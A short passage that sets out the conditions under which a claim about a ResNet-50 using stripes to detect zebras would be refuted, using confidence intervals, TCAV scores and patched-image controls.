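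For the ResNet-50, the claim fails if the edits pass inspection and the whole 95% interval for the effect lies below 2. An interval from 0.1 to 0.9 would refute it even if the TCAV score were 1.0 at every layer. An interval from 1 to 5 would leave the question open, and more photographs would be needed. The claim would also fail if the patched zebras scored as high as the restriped ones, even if the plain coat caused a large drop, because the network would be responding to bold black and white patterns rather than to stripes.
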